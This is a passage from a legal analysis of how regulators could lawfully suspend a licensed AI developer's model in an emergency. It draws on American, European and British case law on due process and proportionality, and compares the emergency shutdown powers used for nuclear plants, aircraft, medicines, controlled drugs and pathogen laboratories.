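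Those remarks were not necessary to the decision, and the facts favoured the government because this type of rifle had made up only 20 per cent of the company's import inventory in 1988. A developer with a single model could lose all its income during a suspension, and a long suspension might destroy most of the model's value. The developer's claim would be stronger than Gun South's, but it would still have to overcome the argument that the government was protecting the public and had kept nothing for itself.

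A legislature can choose to compensate licence holders even if the constitution doesn't require it. Before July 1973, Swedish law generally entitled landowners to compensation if they lost a gravel permit after complying with its conditions. Such a rule makes regulators consider the cost, though it may also make them hesitate in an emergency. Sweden ended this entitlement for permits more than ten years old, which led to a European case about a permit holder who had done nothing wrong.

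### Proportionality in Europe

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, and *Tre Traktörer* extended that protection to licences. The case concerned a Swedish company that ran a restaurant. A tax audit had found discrepancies of about 93,000 kronor in the restaurant's alcohol sales under its previous operator, which had the same owner. A criminal court acquitted the owner, but officials decided that the bookkeeping showed she was unsuitable and revoked the alcohol licence with immediate effect. The company said it had to close the restaurant the next day.

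The European Court of Human Rights held that the economic interests connected with running the restaurant were possessions, and that withdrawing the licence interfered with them. It classed the withdrawal as a control on the use of property rather than a confiscation, because the company still had its lease and other assets. Such a control must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the holder's rights. The Court thought the withdrawal severe but found no violation of the right to property. It did find that Sweden had violated the right to a fair hearing, because the company could not challenge the decision in court. Pinheiro Farinha (1989), in *Case of Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden*, dissented from the fair-hearing finding, arguing that serving alcohol was an activity the authorities permitted and not a civil right.

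Officials had at least found fault with the company's owner. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Fredin v. Sweden (No. 1)* (1991), they revoked a gravel permit purely to protect nature. Anders and Maria Fredin had invested about 2.25 million kronor in their pit and its quay, and they put their total loss at 28 million or more. They got no compensation for it. The Court again treated the measure as a control on use and found it proportionate, for these reasons:

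- The law had allowed officials to revoke old permits since 1973, seven years before the Fredins began to invest.
- Officials had never promised that the digging could continue, and had said so when they approved the quay.
- The Fredins had three years to close the pit, which officials later extended by eleven months.

Holders sometimes win. In *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008), a regulator invalidated the licences of the country's largest internet provider because the company had failed to report a change of address. The Court found this drastic response to a minor lapse disproportionate and objected that the regulator had treated other companies more leniently. *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015) involved no lapse. The applicant's family had sold tobacco in its grocery in Sopron since the 1990s, according to the judgment on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. Hungary then turned tobacco retailing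 into a state monopoly, and the family lost its licence. The Court found that this violated the right to property.

An AI regulator acting in an emergency could not give three years' notice, but it could offer a short suspension and a clear way to have the licence restored, which neither Swedish business had. It could also argue that the suspension was foreseeable if the law already allowed suspension for harm when the developer invested. So a legislature that wants this power should probably enact it early, before developers build businesses on licences that can't be suspended for harm.

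### Legitimate expectation in Britain

These European rules also apply in Britain, through the Human Rights Act 1998. British judges also have their own doctrine, called legitimate expectation. If a public body makes a clear promise, a court may hold it to the promise unless it has a good enough public reason to break it. In *Ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular home for the rest of her life. The Court of Appeal would not let the authority close the home, because it had no overriding reason to do so.

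Gun South would have had a better argument in Britain. The Bureau had told the company at least twice that the suspension did not cover rifles bought under existing permits, but the 11th Circuit upheld the suspension anyway. A British court would have examined those assurances closely, though public safety might still have outweighed them.

A licence alone is a weak promise, particularly if its terms mention suspension. Ardley would need something more, such as a letter from the regulator promising to leave the model online while the company worked on a fix. A promise about procedure could also help. The Gambling Commission says that it will "engage with the licensee initially" before it suspends, and a gambling company that heard nothing until the order arrived could ask a court to enforce that commitment.

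### Ardley under two statutes

Suppose Congress allows suspension on only two grounds, breach of a licence condition and lying in the application. The regulator has the researchers' findings and Ardley's own report confirming them, but neither ground applies. The exception in section 558 wouldn't help, because it excuses the regulator from giving notice but doesn't give it the power to suspend. The regulator could claim an implied power, as the Bureau did in *Gun South*, but Ardley would answer that Congress listed the grounds and didn't include danger. Ardley would have a good chance of winning, especially now that judges no longer defer to the agency's reading of the statute.

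The regulator might do better to amend the licence, if the statute allows it. It could add a new condition requiring Ardley to block the new way of questioning the model within seven days, and suspend the licence for breach of that condition if Ardley missed the deadline. The model would stay online for that week. Without a power to amend, the regulator could only ask Ardley to stop, or hope that another agency had a law it could use.

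Suppose the statute also lets the regulator suspend a deployment licence if it reasonably believes the model poses a serious risk to public safety, "whether or not the holder has broken a rule". The regulator can then suspend the licence for this one model on the day Ardley reports the problem. It should record its evidence and explain why the danger is too urgent for the usual notice. Ardley can keep repairing the model and training its successor.

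Ardley could still sue. It would have trouble claiming surprise, because this ground for suspension was in the law when it applied for the licence, and a few weeks offline probably wouldn't entitle it to compensation. Its best argument is that a smaller measure would have worked, such as restricting the model to the firms that are repairing the vulnerable software. A European court would consider whether the suspension was proportionate given that option, while an American court would consider whether the regulator had been arbitrary in rejecting it. The regulator should state in the order what would end the suspension, for example independent testers finding that they can no longer reproduce the attack.

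## What hearing is owed when a suspension takes effect at once?

If the regulator suspends Ardley's licence on the day that Ardley reports the danger, the company loses income before it can argue its case. American law usually allows this in an emergency, as long as the company gets a real hearing soon afterwards. This rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment, which puts the same limit on the states. Lawyers call the part that covers notice and hearings procedural due process. Because Ardley is entitled to its licence, this protection applies even if danger is one of the grounds for suspension.

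### The three factors

American judges use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing the government owes. In 1972, officials reviewing Eldridge's disability benefits sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that they thought he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, and they stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing only after that, and a decision would have taken more than a year. He sued, arguing that the hearing had to come first.

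He lost by six votes to two. The Court told judges to weigh three things:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a full hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. Eldridge's benefits did not depend on need, and he would have received back pay if he had won. The judges also thought the risk of error was modest, because most disability decisions depend on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and officials had shown Eldridge their reasons and invited a reply. The Court weighed this against the expense of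 holding many more hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridge family had lost their home and were sleeping in one bed.

Eldridge had notice and a chance to answer before he lost anything, so this decision is about how elaborate a prior hearing must be, and it isn't authority for acting with no warning.

The Court also said that the risk of error should be judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That test makes sense for a programme that paid about 3.7 million people a year. It would be harder to apply to frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them, and a judge would probably have to look closely at the evidence against the one company in court.

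### Acting before any hearing

The oldest of the main cases on acting before a hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told the company to hand over 47 barrels of frozen poultry for destruction, claiming that it had gone bad. The company refused, and the city stopped its whole business, with about $2 million of other people's goods in the warehouse. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

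The Court upheld the city's power to seize and destroy bad food without a prior hearing. It thought a legislature could reasonably decide that waiting was unsafe, since someone would have to guard the barrels and a hearing might drag on. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the food was unfit. The company objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. Ardley would not have that problem, since a suspended model still exists and both sides can test it.

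The case is less helpful to a regulator that wants to close the whole company. The Court said that stopping all of the warehouse's trade seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press this point, so the Court did not rule on it, but the remark is a good argument for suspending one model and leaving the others online.

Ardley's remedy would also be worse than the poultry owner's. An owner who won could recover the value of the food. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an unlawful suspension but cannot award damages, so Ardley might get its licence back but never recover the weeks of lost revenue.

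*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the principle beyond urgent danger. Nobody claimed that the product, a food supplement called Nutrilite made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins, was harmful. Officials objected to a booklet that salesmen used with it. An early version claimed that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped people with ulcers, deafness and a "lack of ambition". Between September and December 1948, the government seized shipments eleven times without first giving the distributor a hearing.

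The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the seizures. It said that where only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough, and compared the officials' decision to a grand jury's indictment, which can ruin someone's reputation before any trial. Justice Jackson dissented because the trial court had found that the government brought the cases in scattered places to harass the company, and the majority did not address that finding.

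An AI regulator should be careful about relying on *Ewing*, because the food officials in that case could not seize anything on their own authority. They had to persuade the Attorney General to bring a case, and each seizure began a lawsuit in which the distributor could defend itself. Those checks are absent when a regulator signs its own order against Ardley.

In both the poultry case and *Ewing*, officials were stopping particular goods, and the owners had due-process rights because the goods were their property. Those rights did not depend on a licence, so an unlicensed developer could make the same claim if an order took its equipment or stopped it from using its own model.

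**Drivers' licences.** The Court took a stricter view in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had been in an accident, unless the driver put up money to cover possible claims. It offered a hearing but refused to consider whether the driver was at fault. The Court held that, except in an emergency, the state had to decide, before suspending a licence, whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable.

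Eight years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to suspend a driver's licence before a hearing. Donald Montrym was in a collision in May 1976. The police arrested him for drunk driving, and he refused a breath test. About twenty minutes later, after speaking to a lawyer, he changed his mind, but the police would not give him the test. A judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge on 2 June. Five days later the state still suspended his licence for 90 days, because state law made suspension automatic for refusing the test.

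The vote was five to four. The majority thought the risk of error was low because the facts were simple and a police officer had seen them happen. The suspension could not exceed 90 days, and Montrym could have asked a registry office for a hearing that same day. The state also had strong evidence of danger, since drunk drivers had accounted for 283 of its 884 traffic deaths in 1975. The Court said officials generally need only a "reasonably reliable basis" for the facts they act on when a prompt later hearing is available.

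In his dissent, Justice Stewart pointed out that a later hearing can shorten a suspension but can't undo it, and that the state was punishing Montrym for refusing to cooperate rather than removing a dangerous driver from the road. The first objection would help Ardley, but the second wouldn't, since Ardley has cooperated fully and would lose its licence only because of the danger.

The closest case to a modern regulator's emergency order is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). In December 1986 a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. In January 1987 the FDIC suspended him from his post without hearing him first. The order did not suspend the bank's licence or close the bank.

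All the justices who heard the case agreed that the FDIC could suspend the bank officer before giving him a hearing, because depositors might lose confidence in the bank and an independent grand jury had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. The FDIC's order came almost six weeks after the indictment, so its case seems to have depended less on the need for speed than on the quality of the evidence. AI has no equivalent of the grand jury, but a regulator could get a similar check by having outside testers reproduce a dangerous result before it signs the order. This might take a day or two.

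### How soon must the later hearing come?

On the same day as *Mackey*, the Supreme Court decided *Barry v. Barchi*, about a licensed trainer of harness-racing horses in New York. One of his horses tested positive for a drug after a race, and the state suspended his licence for 15 days. He said he knew nothing about the drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, because the test gave it good reason to suspect him. But New York's law set no deadline for the hearing and then gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide. The trainer could serve his whole suspension before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it. The Court held that this violated due process.

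The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDIC's suspension law because it set deadlines. Congress had added them after an earlier version, which provided no hearing before or after a suspension, lost in court in 1976. The FDIC had to hold a hearing within 30 days of a request and decide within another 60. The Court thought even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable, partly because a suspended banker also has an interest in a decision that isn't rushed.

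So a 90-day wait for a decision can be lawful for a banker even though a 15-day suspension can be unlawful for a horse trainer, because the hearing must come soon enough to make a difference. If Ardley needs three weeks to fix its model, a decision after 90 days would be useless to it, leaving the company in the trainer's position. A hearing within a few days and a ruling within a week or two would be much safer for the government. The FRONTIER Act bill sets its own timetable for hearings on emergency orders, which a court could compare with how long an order is likely to last.

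The hearing can be less formal than a trial. In *Mallen*, the Court held that the FDIC could let the hearing officer decide whether to take oral testimony. Much of the evidence about a model consists of test records, which, like X-rays, are easier to submit in writing than to describe aloud. Letting Ardley's engineers demonstrate their fix might still be worthwhile, because a test that anyone can watch could settle more questions than an argument between two experts about a test.

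### Notice in Britain

British judges are less willing to treat a later hearing as a substitute for an earlier one. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered Britain's financial sector, without warning, to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it believed the bank had helped finance Iran's nuclear programme. The order shut the bank out of the British financial market without suspending a licence.

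In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have told the bank about its planned order and let it respond. Officials owe that duty when they use a severe power against a named company, unless the statute excludes it or notice would be impossible, impractical or pointless. The majority did not think it was enough that the bank could challenge the order in court once it was in force.

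A British regulator would therefore probably have to contact Ardley first, even if it gave the company only a few hours to reply. Ardley itself reported the danger and is unlikely to react recklessly to the warning. Giving notice would be harder to justify with a developer that might publish its model's weights before the order took effect.

Bank Mellat also won, by a narrower majority, on the ground that the Treasury had not justified singling it out when the problem the Treasury described affected Iranian banks generally. American law has a weaker version of this protection. Mark and Scher discuss a case in which a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner in exchange for a water connection, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court held that a person can complain of being singled out if there is no rational basis for the difference. Mark and Scher think an AI developer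 would rarely win on this ground, but they advise regulators to document their evidence. If a competitor's model fails the same test as Ardley's, the regulator should either suspend both licences or record why it didn't.

### Weighing Ardley's case

Ardley's private interest is large, because it may never recover the income and customers it loses. But the loss is commercial, and judges have required the most procedure where a mistake could leave someone unable to buy food. A company with investors and a credit line is far from that kind of hardship. The interest grows as the suspension continues, so a six-month suspension would call for more procedure than a six-day one.

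The risk of error is harder to assess. The tests are so immature that two competent teams may disagree about a result. That is a reason to require more procedure than in *Mackey*, where a police officer only had to report that a driver had refused a test. Ardley is in a weak position to dispute the researchers' findings, since it confirmed them itself. But it could still dispute how much the model adds to what skilled attackers can already do, and whether a filter or a restricted list of users would be enough. Both are matters of judgement, and Ardley knows more about them than the regulator does. A phone call and a few hours for a written answer would be a small burden and could prevent a serious mistake. Even the 90 minutes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic in June 2026 would be enough to point out an obvious error, though not to run new tests.

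The government's interest is strongest if the harm would be irreversible. Once an attacker has working code, switching off the model won't take it back. Holding a full hearing before the order could leave the model available for weeks, and a public hearing might also reveal the new way of questioning the model to more people.

On these facts the regulator would probably win. It could suspend the licence the same day, ideally after a short exchange with Ardley, and hold the full hearing within days. Several changes could reverse that:

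- The evidence is one unpublished test that nobody has repeated, or a complaint from a competitor.
- The regulator has known about the problem for two months and has no good explanation for waiting.
- The model finds only flaws that are already public and that software firms have fixed.
- Ardley has published the weights, so the suspension would hurt the company without keeping the model from attackers.
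- The order covers all of Ardley's models, though the evidence concerns one.
- The statute sets no deadline for the later hearing, or lets the official who signed the order decide whether it was justified.

A court could still uphold an order based on imperfect tests if the possible harm was very great and the suspension very short. It would have much less reason to excuse the lack of a deadline, because the government can easily set one.

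### Is the due-process risk really small?

Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about approval rules for AI "negligible". They are probably right when a regulator refuses permission before release. A developer that has never held a licence has only a weak claim to one. It isn't earning money from the model yet, and no customers depend on the model. The regulator can also take time over the evidence, and ask for more tests if the first are unclear, because the model stays off the market in the meantime.

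An immediate shutdown is harder to defend on each of these points. The developer has a licence and a business built on it, the regulator has little time, and a mistake also hurts users, including any who were using the model to repair software. Mark and Scher partly recognise this difference. Relying on *Bell*, they say a court may require a hearing on a developer's level of fault before the government ends its licence. Georgia had to consider fault in that case because its law was built around liability. If a suspension depended only on whether a model is dangerous, the hearing would need to address the danger rather than fault.

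Mark and Scher also expect courts to make an exception for imminent danger. They argue that the Supreme Court has allowed officials to act against diseased food before a hearing, and that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous. The comparison is fair about the size of the harm, but it leaves out the risk of error. An inspector can open a barrel and find out whether poultry is rotten, but nobody can yet inspect a model and establish with similar confidence that it is about to escape human control. A court might give great weight to a possible catastrophe and still ask why the regulator believed this model would cause one. Mark and Scher themselves say the government would need evidence of an impending emergency.

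One suggestion is to let licences lapse unless the developer renews them in time, so that nobody acquires an indefinite entitlement. But under section 558, a timely renewal application keeps the old licence in force, so this would help less than it seems unless Congress also exempted AI licences from that section.

It might be better to limit the emergency order itself. Suppose the first order expired after seven days unless the regulator held a hearing and proved that the danger remained. The regulator could still act within hours, and Ardley would lose at most a week's income on evidence it had not been able to challenge.

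## How do regulators of other dangerous technologies stop a licensed activity?

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines can stop a licensed activity at once and hold the hearing afterwards. Most can do so on grounds of harm. Their powers differ most in how soon someone else reviews the decision. An American pilot can get a first ruling in about a week, close to the seven-day limit that would protect Ardley. But an airline may wait many months to fly a type of plane that the government has grounded.

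| Power, and what it stops | Trigger | Who decides | Notice before the order | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, immediate order: suspends or changes a licence | Public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | None | Until a further order | Agency hearing officer, usually within 15 days |
| Nuclear, wartime power: suspends licences | Congress declares war or a national emergency | NRC | None specified | No limit specified | Agency hearing on request |
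| Aviation, emergency certificate action: suspends a licence | Safety and the public interest, in an emergency | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Reasons, but no chance to answer | Set by the order, unless the holder wins an appeal | Separate board: 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the whole case |
| Aviation, emergency order: stops the use of a product | An emergency affecting air safety | FAA | None | Until the FAA lifts it | Federal appeals court |
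| Medicines: suspends a product's approval | "Imminent hazard" to public health | Health Secretary in person | None | Until the hearing process ends | Expedited agency hearing |
| Controlled drugs: suspends a registration | Imminent danger caused by the holder's failure to comply | Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | None | Until the case ends, including appeals | Agency hearing, though a court can lift the order sooner |
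| Dangerous pathogens: suspends a registration | A breach, or a need to protect public health | Health or agriculture department | None required | Until the department restores it | Written appeal to the department |

### Nuclear plants

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, lets the NRC suspend any licence under the Act if it judges this necessary for defence and security. This is probably the least useful of the NRC's powers to stop a licensed activity, though it sounds the most dramatic. Congress must first declare a war or a national emergency, and it has not declared war since 1942. If the NRC also seizes nuclear material or orders a plant to operate, the government must pay for the damage this causes, but the section does not require payment for the suspension itself.

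Section 186, which applies in peacetime, lets the NRC revoke a licence if a report, an inspection or "other means" reveals conditions that would have justified refusing it in the first place. Congress wrote this power into the statute, whereas the judges in *Gun South* had to infer a similar one. A similar clause in an AI law would cover Ardley if the regulator would have refused its licence had it known what the model could do.

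Before revoking a licence, the NRC must normally give the notice that section 558 requires. In cases of "extreme importance" to defence or public safety, however, it may enter a plant and run it before going through the usual procedures, and must then pay for its use. Under section 187, the terms of every licence can change when Congress amends the Act or the NRC amends its rules, so an operator cannot insist on keeping its original conditions.

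In an emergency, the NRC would be more likely to use an immediately effective order. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, also known as 10 CFR 2.202:

1. The NRC sends the licence holder an order that alleges violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that it thinks justify the action.
2. The order takes effect at once if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful.
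3. The holder has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, unless the order sets a different deadline. It can also ask the hearing officer to cancel the order's immediate effect.
4. NRC staff reply to that request within five days, and the officer must decide quickly.

Regulators can stop a licensed activity because of the harm it could cause. In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had designed their pipes with a computer program that added up earthquake forces incorrectly. The fault was in the design calculations, not in how the operators ran the plants.

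When a holder challenges the immediate effect of an order, the officer asks whether "adequate evidence" supports it. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes a 2005 decision that describes this as evidence that is "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". The staff therefore need more than suspicion, but don't have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. The holder must first produce some evidence that the order is unfounded, and the staff must then persuade the officer that it is justified. The test in that decision also covered whether the holder had violated a requirement, though the regulation accepts hazardous conditions as an alternative.

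This test would suit an AI regulator. An anonymous complaint would not be enough, but if two independent teams had reproduced the attack on Ardley's model, the regulator would probably have adequate evidence, even if experts still disagreed about how much harm would follow.

However, this review gives the licence holder only limited protection. The officer usually rules within 15 days, according to the NRC, but cannot pause the order while considering the challenge. Even if the holder wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide what to do. Under similar rules, an AI developer might persuade the officer that there was no emergency and still have to stay offline until the commissioners decided.

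The NRC can also give orders to people who hold no licence, if their conduct affects the safety of an activity it regulates. It wrote this power into its rules in 1991. In 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, from working in the industry for five years, alleging that he had helped submit information he knew to be incomplete or inaccurate. An AI regulator might want the same power over a cloud company that runs a developer's model but does not need its own licence.

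Anyone an NRC order may harm, not only the licensee, can ask for a hearing, normally within 20 days. If an AI law copied this rule, a hospital that depended on Ardley's model could tell the regulator how the suspension was affecting its patients.

### Aircraft and pilots

Pilots, airlines, aircraft designs and individual aircraft need FAA certificates, which are licences. Under section 44709 of the transport title of the U.S. Code, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate if it concludes after an investigation that air safety and the public interest require this, even if it finds no violation.

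A certificate holder can ordinarily respond to the FAA's reasons before a suspension and keep operating while it appeals. In an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately and a pilot must hand over the certificate, as *How to file Emergency Appeals* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains. The NTSB is a separate agency that investigates accidents and hears these appeals. The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the Board then has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, the suspension is on hold until the Board decides the full appeal, which it must do within 60 days of filing. Either side can then go to court.

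Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Until then, the FAA could keep a suspension in force throughout the appeal just by stating that an emergency existed. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, pilots' unions and airline associations supported the change because they thought certificate holders had no due process at this stage.

Review by a separate agency, as the Board provides for FAA decisions, is probably the best model for an AI regulator. The Board is independent of the FAA, is not bound by its findings of fact, and can let the holder resume operating within days. British gambling companies that replied to the Gambling Commission's consultation were uneasy that officials would hear challenges to suspensions imposed by officials. The Commission answered that different people would decide, and that its commissioners are not its employees. Using separate staff helps, but a separate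 agency is more convincing. For AI, it would be difficult to find enough experts for two agencies when even one might struggle to hire them.

The FAA used a different power when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited American airlines from flying the plane anywhere, and everyone else from flying it in American territory.

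The order left every certificate in force, including Boeing's type certificate, which is the licence for the design, and the airlines' licences to operate. The FAA had restricted only one product, so the airlines could keep flying their other planes. The licences still helped the FAA enforce the order, because an airline that disobeyed could have lost its licence.

The FAA relied on a statute that lets its head act "with or without notice" if he or she believes there is an emergency affecting air safety. The statute also requires the agency to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately, but the FAA's order said only that it intended to start one "as appropriate". The order set no end date and mentioned only one route of review, a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days, which is much less protection than an individual pilot gets.

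The FAA's evidence was fairly thin at first. New data from the Ethiopian wreckage and from satellite tracking showed "some similarities" between the two accidents, which made a shared cause possible, but the FAA did not claim to know that the design was at fault. This evidence seems a reasonable basis for an emergency order when hundreds of people could die, but a weak basis for a grounding that lasts 20 months. The case for a grounding has to get stronger the longer it lasts, and an independent reviewer would have helped to check that it did.

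The FAA also acted late. It was still reaffirming the safety of the 737 MAX after dozens of other countries had grounded it (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). President Trump then announced the emergency order himself (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019), although the statute gives the decision to the head of the FAA. In practice, grounding a major manufacturer's planes is also a political decision, and orders against large AI developers are likely to be political too.

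The order also had well-designed exceptions. Planes already in the air could continue to their nearest planned landing. Owners could get special permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could get experimental certificates to test changes. A similar order against Ardley might let users finish urgent work in progress and engineers test a fix, while blocking everyone else.

The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020. By then it had approved Boeing's instructions for modifying the planes, and that day it set new minimum training for pilots, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The changes included new flight-control software. For planes already in American service, the FAA replaced the emergency order with an airworthiness directive, an ordinary but binding safety rule that required owners to correct the fault before the next flight. Operators also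 had to complete the new training and maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020).

The grounding of the MD-11 was more recent and shorter, mainly because investigators found the cause sooner. A UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 after an engine came off during take-off. The FAA grounded all MD-11s five days later, according to TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight* (2026). By 20 November the NTSB had reported fatigue cracks in a part that held the engine to the wing. FedEx was flying its MD-11s again in May 2026, after replacing a bearing and agreeing to closer inspections.

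Boeing, which had taken over the plane's maker, had documented four earlier failures of the part by 2011 but decided that they did not threaten safe flight, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall's deadly UPS* (2026). FedEx lost the use of its planes even though it had not had the accident. It estimated that the grounding could cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet during the grounding. A temporary order can permanently end the use of a product if the owner decides that repair isn't worth the wait.

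### Medicines

A drug approval is a licence to sell one product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the approval after a hearing if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe. Section 355(e) of the federal food and drug law also lets the Health Secretary suspend the approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company then gets prompt notice and an expedited hearing.

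The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, so the FDA's scientists cannot make it. The rule ensures that a senior politician takes responsibility for a drastic step. It also means someone with little technical knowledge and many other duties has to be persuaded first.

Health Secretaries seem to have used the power to suspend a drug's approval as an imminent hazard only once. The drug was phenformin, a diabetes treatment that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA had already begun the ordinary withdrawal process, but that would have taken many months. In July 1977 the Secretary, Joseph Califano, suspended the approval. Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing the drug sued in *Forsham v. Califano*, arguing that an imminent hazard meant a sudden crisis. The court left the suspension in place, and the FDA made the withdrawal permanent in November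 1978.

Califano gave patients about 90 days to switch to other treatments before the suspension took full effect. Stopping a diabetes drug overnight could have harmed the people he was trying to protect. Suddenly suspending an AI model that hospitals had built into their work could also harm patients, but 90 days would be far too long if attackers could use the model in the meantime.

The FDA's definition of an imminent hazard is worth copying. Under its regulations, a danger qualifies if it needs correcting immediately and is too serious to continue during a hearing. An official can find an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events that may lead to injury, before anybody has been hurt. Whether a danger is "imminent" therefore depends partly on how long a hearing takes. Ardley's model would probably meet the test, since attackers could use it before a full hearing ended.

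The FDA may rarely use this power because companies usually withdraw a drug when the agency asks. A company that refuses risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation with doctors. AI developers might also comply with a regulator's request, but only if the regulator could force them to stop.

### Controlled drugs and the law of 2016

Doctors, pharmacies and wholesalers need a DEA registration to handle controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. This registration is a licence, because the DEA can refuse it. Under section 824(d) of the Controlled Substances Act, the DEA can suspend a registration when it starts proceedings to revoke it, if the DEA finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The suspension lasts until the proceedings end, including any court review, unless the DEA or a court lifts it sooner.

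For decades the Act did not define "imminent danger", until Congress added a definition in April 2016 through the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The DEA must now find "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. The threat must also result from the holder's failure to keep effective controls against the diversion of drugs to illegal buyers or to meet its other legal duties.

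Supporters of the change said that companies needed to know what the phrase meant, and that sudden suspensions could cut off patients with a real need for painkillers. Both concerns were fair, but the definition greatly narrowed the suspension power in two ways.

First, it added a breach requirement to a ground based on harm. A wholesaler that had met every duty could not have its licence suspended immediately, however dangerous its shipments had become. Ardley would have a complete defence under a law with this wording.

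The definition also requires the DEA to show a "substantial likelihood" of an "immediate threat", which is itself only a risk of harm. This is particularly hard to prove against a wholesaler, because its pills pass through a pharmacy and usually a doctor's prescription before they hurt anyone. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and his co-author Katherine Legel argued in the *Marquette Law Review* in 2017 that the change had made it almost impossible to suspend a drug company in this way. An AI model is also several steps from the final harm, since somebody has to use its answer to attack a hospital or make a weapon.

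The DEA's immediate suspensions collapsed before Congress changed the definition in the 2016 law, which people often blame for the fall. Bernstein and Higham reported in The Washington Post in October 2016 that the agency's immediate suspension orders fell from 65 in the 2011 financial year to nine in 2014, a drop of 86 per cent. According to the same article, some field investigators thought the agency's lawyers had begun to demand much more evidence. The law therefore didn't cause the fall, though it probably made a recovery harder.

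A later case suggests what effect the new definition had. In May 2018 the DEA immediately suspended Morris & Dickson, a wholesaler in Louisiana. A federal judge blocked the order within days, and the DEA withdrew it and continued with the ordinary process, which did not lead to a revocation order until May 2023. One case can't show how much of this was due to the new definition and how much to weaknesses in the DEA's evidence. It does illustrate how long revocation can take when a regulator loses an emergency power and has to rely on the ordinary process.

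An AI law could fail in both ways. If Congress demanded proof that a model was about to cause deaths, the regulator might never have enough evidence to act before an attack. A better definition would help little if the agency's lawyers were too cautious to sign an order. Publishing how many orders staff requested and how many the agency issued would at least reveal the second problem.

### Pathogens and satellites

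American laboratories must register with the health or agriculture department before they handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. The department can suspend a laboratory's registration if it breaks the rules, or if suspension is necessary to protect public health and safety. The laboratory must then stop work, secure its samples and follow instructions about what to do with them. The duty to secure materials is important for AI as well, because a thief could still steal a suspended model's weights.

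The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended research at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, in July 2019 after finding problems, including with its wastewater treatment. It allowed some of the research to resume in November and the rest the following March. A suspension can end in stages, with the safest or most valuable work restarting first.

The US Commerce Department licenses **commercial satellite imaging** companies. When national security requires it, the government can temporarily restrict what some of them photograph or sell, which people in the industry call shutter control. The company keeps its licence during the restriction. To suspend or terminate the licence, the department has to ask a federal court for an order. Having a judge review the case first protects the company but slows the process.

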